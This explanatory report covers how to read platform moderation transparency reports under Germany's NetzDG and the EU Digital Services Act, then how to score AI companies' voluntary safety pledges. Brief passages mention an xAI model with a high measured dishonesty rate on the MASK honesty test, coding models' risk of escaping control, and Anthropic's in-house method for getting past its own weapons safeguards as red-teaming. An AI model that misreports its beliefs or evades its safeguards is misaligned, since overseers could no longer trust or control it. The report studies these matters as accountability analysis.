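A moderation report typically gives the number of user notices, posts removed or restricted, appeals, and errors by automated systems, along with response times and the number of moderators working in each language. Most of these figures need careful reading. A fast response time covers only the messages the company counts as notices. A moderator who speaks three languages can be counted under all three, so a team of 100 such moderators may look like 300.

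The removal count is the most misleading figure, because interpreting it requires knowing how much violating content there was to remove. Two platforms could each host a billion posts in a year and report 900,000 removals, all of them correct, yet leave up very different amounts of violating content.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Removed | 900,000 | 900,000 |
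| Missed | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Recall (share of violating posts removed) | 90% | 47% |
| Precision (share of removals that were correct) | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy (share of all posts handled correctly) | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Platform B misses ten times as many violating posts, but only recall shows the difference clearly, because the two platforms have identical removal counts and precision. Accuracy barely differs because nearly all posts are harmless, so even a system that removed nothing would be at least 99.8% accurate on both platforms.

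A company can estimate its precision by rechecking a sample of its removals. To estimate recall, it has to sample the posts it left up. A reviewer who checked 100,000 randomly chosen posts still online would find about 10 violations on Platform A and about 100 on Platform B. A company can manage a check of that size, but an outsider cannot draw a random sample without the company's help.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) had no figures for the total content on eight social media platforms, so in *The DSA Transparency Database* they divided moderation actions by the number of logged-in users, a measure they call useful but faulty. Over 100 days, TikTok recorded 1.36 actions per user and X (formerly Twitter) recorded 0.008. TikTok may moderate more strictly than X, have more violating content, or record more of its moderation actions.

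### Facebook's complaint form in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was an early attempt to make such reports compulsory. Social networks that received more than 100 complaints a year about unlawful content had to report every six months on how they handled those complaints, according to Taylor Wessing's *Enforcing the German Network Enforcement Act*. The duty applied to Facebook from January 2018 (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*).

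According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019), Facebook gave users two ways to complain, but its figures for NetzDG, the new German law, included only complaints made through the channel created for that law. If a user flagged a post with the ordinary tool, the complaint was left out, even if the post broke both German criminal law and Facebook's own rules and Facebook removed it within the hour. The total therefore depended on how Facebook had designed its complaint pages and on whether it treated a complaint as a matter of law or of its own rules.

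Facebook reported 1,048 complaints for the second half of 2018. Twitter and YouTube each reported well over a quarter of a million for the whole year, according to The Hans India's *Facebook fined 2 million euros by German authorities*. A gap of more than a hundredfold between large networks was a good reason to look at how Facebook was counting. The larger figures are not necessarily better measures of illegal content, though, since a complaint form that is easy to use also attracts complaints about lawful posts.

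In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018. The office objected that the report gave an incomplete number of complaints, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019) says the office also objected to missing information about moderators' language skills and training. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law and that the law was unclear.

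The regulator challenged the report, so this was not a shared pretence. It could do so easily, by comparing the companies' totals and trying the forms. But even a full count of complaints would not have shown how much illegal content Facebook missed, because users complain only about posts they see and choose to report.

### The layers of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since largely replaced the German law. It places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must produce several overlapping kinds of evidence.

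| Layer | What it contains | What limits its value |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Periodic totals for notices, actions, appeals, automation and moderators by language | The company decides how to count |
| Transparency Database | A "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision, open to the public | The record describes the decision but does not include the post |
| Risk assessment | A yearly analysis of dangers such as illegal content and harm to children, with the measures taken against them | The law sets few benchmarks for a good assessment |
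| Independent audit | A yearly opinion on whether the company met its duties | The company chooses and pays the auditor |

Each removal should appear both in the report's totals and in the database, so an error or false figure in one will create a visible mismatch unless the company repeats it in the other.

These duties will soon also apply to an AI company. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, after the company declared 159.1 million EU users, and its duties start at the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

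### What happened when researchers compared the counts

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined about 131 million records that 16 platforms, including shops and app stores, submitted over ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them, the platform cited a breach of its own terms rather than of the law. Facebook's choice in Germany to cite its own rules had become the norm. The DSA allows this, and house rules are easier to apply across 27 countries, but it means nobody can use the database to count illegal posts.

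The reasons given for decisions also contained little detail, although the DSA requires them to be clear and specific. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half of the records, used the same standard text in 99.5% of its own. Facebook and Instagram had only two texts for the facts of a case, one for content and one for accounts, and both stated only that the terms of use had been breached. The Commission's design made this easier, because only eight of the 33 fields describing a decision were always compulsory. The optional field for a link to the broken rule was empty in 99.9% of records.

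Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from September 2023, with the platforms' own reports. In its own report, X counted about 2.05 million actions over 54 days and said that it had automated 74% of those against accounts. It submitted only 466,000 records to the database over the 100 days and marked none as automated. It also recorded every decision as made on the day the content appeared, which is implausible for human moderators. TikTok reported that it had removed 45% of non-advertising content automatically, but the figure in the database was 95%.

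Some errors had innocent causes. Snapchat recorded hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies that national authorities appoint, when no authority had appointed any. Snapchat already ran its own programme with the same name and had probably confused the two.

In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the reports, partly to make such comparisons easier. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the new reports from the same eight platforms against 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The two columns below count actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and they should match.

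| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

In YouTube's two rows, the company's report and the database agree to within 2% on advertisements, but the report contains about 176 times as many actions on user content as the database does. Since YouTube can match the advertisement figures so closely, it can presumably match the user content figures too.

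For actions that began with a user's notice, the database instead showed more than Snapchat's report did, with about 1.76 million compared with 2,961. Snapchat might have filed some of its own-initiative actions under the wrong heading. But even if the whole surplus was mislabelled, it would explain only about 9% of the 19.1 million own-initiative actions missing from the database.

These mismatches do not show which count is right or why the counts differ. Trujillo and colleagues list differences in interpretation, counting rules and time periods among the possible causes, and suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two sets of data. Deception seems unlikely to explain most of the mismatches, since a company that wanted to mislead would make its two public counts agree. More likely explanations are weak coordination within the company and a regulator that has not penalized mismatches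 heavily.

The same problem had persisted for two years by then. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that platforms formally comply but omit many optional details that would make the records informative. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that many platforms do not clearly explain how they compile their statistics. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission held a workshop on the database and the reports with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026. This suggests it was still trying to improve the data.

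### Limits on researchers' access

Even if the two counts matched perfectly, a researcher could not judge whether a removal was correct, because the database does not include the posts themselves. It also has no record of what the platform missed. The DSA gives researchers a right to platform data, which is meant to fill these gaps.

Companies have made that right hard to use. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Hill reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, denied any breach and said it had changed its data access tools to comply. In a final decision two months later, the Commission found that researchers could no longer independently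 access X's public data and that its application process was full of obstacles, according to IRIS Merlin's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

None of the 23 audit reports published in 2025 gave a negative opinion on researchers' access to data, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG also notes that auditors had done limited testing of this access and that open investigations had restricted what they could conclude. The lack of negative opinions was therefore poor evidence that access worked.

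### Three rounds of audits

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) recounts how doubts about platforms' self-reported data led to repeated calls for verification. The yearly audit is meant to provide it. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that in 2024 the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG audited 17 of the 19 services then covered. FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

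The results below follow KPMG, which audits some of these platforms and so has an interest in how well the system appears to work.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Share of opinions on individual duties that were negative | 11% | 6% |

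These figures count against the idea that the audits are empty, because an auditor that merely flattered its client would not give it a negative opinion. But the overall opinion is a crude measure, and a reader learns more from the opinions on individual duties. In 2025, X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's many open investigations. In the same situation, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

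The fall from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms improved, as KPMG concludes. But the percentages leave out duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion, so they can also fall when auditors decline to judge. If an auditor criticises ten duties out of 100 in one year and declines to judge five of those ten in the next, the negative share falls from 10% to about 5% with no change in the platform's conduct.

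Auditors were most cautious about the duties to assess and reduce risks. Albert reviewed all 19 reports from 2024 and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a company had documented its assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, auditors declined to give an opinion on these duties. An industry group that includes the big audit firms had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

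Even when auditors gave an opinion, they could apply different tests. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the rule that influencers must be able to label their advertising. Auditors found all eight compliant, although they disagreed about what the rule required.

FTI was the exception on risk, judging that X had failed to assess how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data contributed to risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. X then declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the next round, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

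A change of auditor can be healthy, and some other EU laws require it. The timing suggests another motive, but nobody has shown that X chose BDO for its caution. After the change, the public record contained no findings on the duties that had previously drawn specific criticisms. Only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors between the two rounds.

Two newly designated platforms, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025. A third round of reports was out by 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a searchable library of the documents. It lets readers compare companies and years, which had been laborious because each report ran to hundreds of pages.

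### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Besides restricting researchers, X had misled users with its paid "blue checkmark" and kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). X has appealed, alleging procedural flaws and bias, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*.

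In 2026 the Commission began to punish weak risk assessments. On 28 May it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an assessment that underestimated the danger of illegal products and lacked solid evidence. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said risk assessments are "not box-ticking exercises" (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). Temu said it respected the law's aims and was considering its options. By late October it had produced a plan that the EU supported (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026).

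On 20 July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) adds that the breaches lasted until at least June 2025 and that AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal. AliExpress's auditor had declined to give an opinion on these duties in 2024, so the audit offered no conclusion on what the regulator later found to be the most serious problem.

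Both fines were against marketplaces, where an outsider can run something close to a road test by buying products. Mystery shoppers found unsafe baby toys on Temu, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*. A regulator cannot test how a platform handles hate speech by buying samples, which may be one reason its risk cases against social media have moved more slowly.

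Several of those cases advanced in 2026. The Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*) and, on 3 December, over scam advertisements. In November it told TikTok to change its recommendation feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In January it opened a new investigation of X over the AI tool Grok, and this investigation also covers X's auditing duties (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*).

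Other cases ended with companies promising changes, as when TikTok made binding commitments to improve its advertising archive. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on complaints and on tools for reporting illegal content (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). That settled part of the October 2025 case without a fine. Whether the settlement improves anything depends on how closely the Commission checks the new tools.

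This record makes it hard to argue that the Commission shares a pretence with the platforms about their risk assessments. It has publicly rejected some of them, and American officials have attacked its decisions as censorship. The evidence in the Commission's favour is weaker for the database. Researchers have published mismatches in it since 2023, and none of the fines against X, Temu and AliExpress concerned inaccurate records. Officials have responded with new templates and a workshop, but platforms have so far had little to fear from leaving the problem unsolved.

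### A procedure for reading the reports

A reader can start by checking the arithmetic, which requires no outside data. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, and X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Such errors are sometimes harmless, but they show that nobody checked the figures before publication.

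Error rates allow a more searching test. Let a be accuracy, p precision and r recall, and let v be the share of tested posts that broke the rules. The system's mistakes consist of violating posts it missed, v(1 − r), and harmless posts it wrongly flagged, vr(1/p − 1). Together they must equal 1 − a, so

v = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p)

Applying this formula to the platforms' error rates, as Trujillo and colleagues collected them in 2026, gives the last column below.

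| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | 145% |

Snapchat's result is impossible, so its three figures cannot describe the same set of posts. They may be averages over countries or come from different tests. TikTok's result is possible, but it implies that 96% of the tested videos broke its rules, which is surely not true of ordinary videos. TikTok probably tested its system on posts it had already flagged, in which case a recall of 94% is little evidence about the posts it never noticed. YouTube's recall of 0.15% looks very poor, but its implied share of violating posts is much closer to what a random sample might contain. Ranking the platforms by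 recall would put YouTube last, perhaps because it used the most demanding test.

The next step is to compare the report with other sources, such as the database, the audit, rivals' reports and the regulator's findings. A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but agreement between two figures is weaker evidence than it seems if the company supplied both. Facebook's report and database records agree fairly well, which shows that Meta counts consistently, but they would agree just as well if Facebook had missed most of the violating posts, because a missed post appears in neither.

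Changes over time are meaningful only if the definitions stayed the same. Pinterest's moderation actions per user rose from about 0.49 in the database's first 100 days to 2.0 in the second half of 2025, a fourfold increase that Trujillo and colleagues found odd. But the later period was 184 days long, which accounts for a factor of 1.84. The number of users in the calculation also fell from 124 million to 85 million, which accounts for another factor of about 1.47. Actions per day rose by only about 52%. The fall in users is puzzling because the earlier figure counted only logged-in users, while the later one was meant to count everyone and so should have been larger.

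Finally, admissions that could hurt a company deserve more weight than its praise of itself. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, meaning that, by its own measure, its automated systems missed nearly half of the violating content. Most rivals reported more than 85%, so Facebook could expect to look worse and had little reason to understate its result. But Facebook's figure is only as reliable as the test behind it, as YouTube's shows, and a company may also admit a small fault to appear frank about larger ones.

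A regulator can act on such admissions, but doing so affects what companies write next. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission noted that Meta had identified the risk from scam advertisements and that this risk stayed largely unchanged over four annual risk assessments. The Commission thus used Meta's own reports as evidence against it. Other companies may respond by reducing their risks or by describing them less plainly, so a report that suddenly contains fewer admissions is worth checking against the previous year's.

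## Scoring voluntary pledges against conduct

The European Commission could fine Temu for a weak risk assessment because a law required one. When a company makes a voluntary pledge, no law defines what it owes and often no official checks. Anyone who wants to know whether it kept its word has to decide what keeping it would look like and then search the public record. A careful scorer does five things:

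1. Split the pledge into parts that a company could keep or break separately.
2. Before looking at any company, decide what evidence would show that it kept each part.
3. Score every company's public conduct against that evidence, up to the same date.
4. Mark the parts that outsiders cannot judge, instead of counting them as kept or broken.
5. Have a second person score everything independently, and publish how often the two disagreed.

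If scorers mark parts of a pledge as unknown, the score becomes a range. Suppose a pledge has 30 parts, and public evidence shows that a company kept 16 and broke four. The other ten are unknown, so the company kept between 53% and 87% of its pledge. A single score of 53% would count all ten as broken, even if the company kept some of them in private.

### A vague pledge and a precise one

The companies that made pledges to the White House from 2023 onward promised to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advance safety research and privacy, and to protect children. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits this pledge into four yes-or-no questions. On trust and safety, a company earned the point if its own documents named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority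 to deal with risks. Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection earned it. More might have passed if the team only had to exist, and possibly none if it had to have delayed a release.

The question about children was also hard to score. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Another scorer could reasonably have withheld the point, because the pledge does not say what would count.

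xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much more precise promise in August 2025. It would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK is a set of questions that tests whether a model faithfully reports what it believes. The promise names a test, a limit and the decision that depends on it, so a scorer needs only the result for each model xAI releases.

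About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) described the model as designed for coding. The company argued that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" (quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*) because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than its predecessor, Grok 4, and few people would use it as a general assistant. But the rule as quoted has no exception for coding models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that coding models arguably pose a greater risk of escaping control because they take actions on their own.

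The release clearly exceeded the limit. Whether xAI broke a promise is slightly less clear, because the framework it published that August describes thresholds that the company "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). Outsiders also cannot know who approved the release, or whether xAI had planned an exception before it saw the result. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reached the same verdict as AI Lab Watch and Gallagher, but it cites AI Lab Watch, so these are not three independent verdicts.

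A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance would typically move the result by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is indistinguishable from 51%, while 71.9% is far over the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reported results from a modified version of MASK. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but nobody can compare the new results with the old limit without knowing how the modification affects scores.

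AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe, and a limit of one half is lenient. But xAI's promise was precise enough for outsiders to see within days that the company had not kept it.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

The White House pledges were the first that leading AI companies made to a government on this scale. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

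| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
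| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues give two figures for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second, which also raises its total from 37% to 47%. Readers can find the error because the paper includes every company's score on every question.

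Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points at random in 53% of cases would agree about half the time. By that standard, the scorers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

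They initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 questions for each company, and each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Such disagreements could explain the gap of about seven points between Microsoft and Amazon, but not the gap of 70 points between OpenAI and Apple.

The watermarking score is inflated because companies that make no sound or image models got full marks for having nothing to watermark. Cohere, which sells text models, got four of its 13 points this way. Without the watermarking questions, its overall score falls from 43% to 35%. The weight security score is too low because companies that mostly do not develop models got zeros for not describing how they protect model weights.

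The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document, and the companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting. This matters most for weight security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Apple's four points out of 30 therefore show that it kept at least 13% of its pledge, but the study alone cannot show how much of the rest it broke. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that at least one company had published something on every weight security question, so the others could probably say more without harm.

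The scores also do not show that the pledges changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways that matched the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. One would expect this pattern if companies mostly kept the promises that already suited their business.

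### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) gave them until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Outsiders could test that part of the pledge, because the text says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If a company could not keep risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

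Nine of the 16 published a framework by the deadline (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI), and xAI published a draft. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, left the choice of benchmarks and thresholds for malicious use to "a future version". Another draft ten days later gave the threshold on a test of practical virology as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The draft was structured like a framework but lacked the numbers a framework needs. xAI openly labelled it a draft and said what was missing, so this was not deception. The finished version came six months late. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported that July.

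Scorers who required more than publication counted fewer companies as compliant. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Its highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

Four more companies joined the pledge later, bringing the total to 20, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from 12 of them. Six have published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has a framework for on-device AI.

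The British government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, did little in public to check whether signatories had kept their commitments, so private organisations did the checking. The update history on the government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit in France opened, but no check on the existing ones.

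When the companies signed the Seoul commitments, officials already had reason to doubt such pledges. Politico had reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access to models they had agreed to at the previous summit. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given those problems, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). An official maintaining a shared pretence might answer a question about an unkept pledge by citing a new one, but press officers also do this on the day of a summit, and the government may have been pressing the companies in private. Its correspondence with signatories that missed the deadline would be better evidence.

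### Google's late reports

Signatories of the Seoul commitments also promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no deadline. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model, and it published a first, short model card about three weeks later. Google gave the model's experimental status as the reason for the delay. A scorer who had decided in advance to require a report on the day of release would mark the commitment as broken, while one who had allowed a month would mark it as kept. The most defensible entry is "kept late" with the number of days, so that readers can apply either standard.

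A second episode concerned what counts as a new model. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

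Nearly tripling a score is surely a material increase, so the duty to evaluate applied regardless of which model was underneath. Google may have met that duty with the further evaluations, but outsiders cannot tell which risks they covered, so this part of the pledge should be scored as unknown. Public reporting was at least a week late.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Another kind of scorecard rates what a company's framework would commit it to if followed, without assessing the company's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The last two columns in the table give framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*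 (2025, 2026), in which a panel of experts also considers what companies do.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
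| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | D+ | D |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% | | |
| Best of each criterion combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% | | |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. It would get 75% in governance, far above the median of 20%, so most companies have not adopted practices that a competitor already promises. It would get only 28% in risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it would measure that risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for this may not exist yet. They do not blame the low totals entirely on the companies, since other industries had decades to develop the practices they use as a benchmark. Their organisation, SaferAI,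 helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

A company can score well on a document it ignores. xAI got 75% for its promises to disclose risk assessments, one of the highest scores on that criterion. Conversely, a company that works carefully but writes little would score poorly.

The July 2026 index has a different weakness, which is that a higher grade can hide the loss of a promise from readers who look only at the grade. Its panel raised Anthropic's framework grade from C+ to B−, while one reviewer thought the company's retreat from its earlier promises had weakened every developer's framework. Both judgements can be right, because the framework had become more detailed but had lost its strongest promise.

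### Promises that became weaker

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google's and xAI's frameworks and found no clear justification for several changes. Google had set one of its thresholds at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version kept "substantially" and removed the number. It also replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance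 function" and allowed Google to defend a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to "we may notify", and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at length. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's promise to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Pausing alone is a heavy sacrifice for a company and may do little for safety if the others carry on. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise, and an earlier version of the policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

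Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a better reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic gave in to it. The regulator in the inspection game has a similar problem, since an agency that must take burdensome action on a finding would rather not look. If a pause is ruinous and the company's own staff decide whether the threshold has been crossed, a strict promise can make the test results less trustworthy. Having someone else run the tests could address this, but Anthropic relaxed the promise instead.

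Anthropic's new approach leaves a better record, because the company publishes a roadmap of goals with target dates and keeps the old wording when it completes or changes one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for getting past the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined, and the deadline was January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with several months of bounties. The company judged its own success, but an outsider can at least compare the result with the original promise.

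The timing of a rule change can be hard to interpret. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the threshold for critical hacking ability. A company that rewrites a rule just as a model approaches its threshold could be loosening the rule to suit the model or applying what it has learned. OpenAI also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, and a commitment of resources on that scale is harder to fake than a written pledge. A scorer should compare the old threshold with the new one and separately record the resources the company committed.

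### Pledges in other industries

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary pledges. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people, the American industry's trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice. In the programme's early years, nobody outside the industry verified that they did, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

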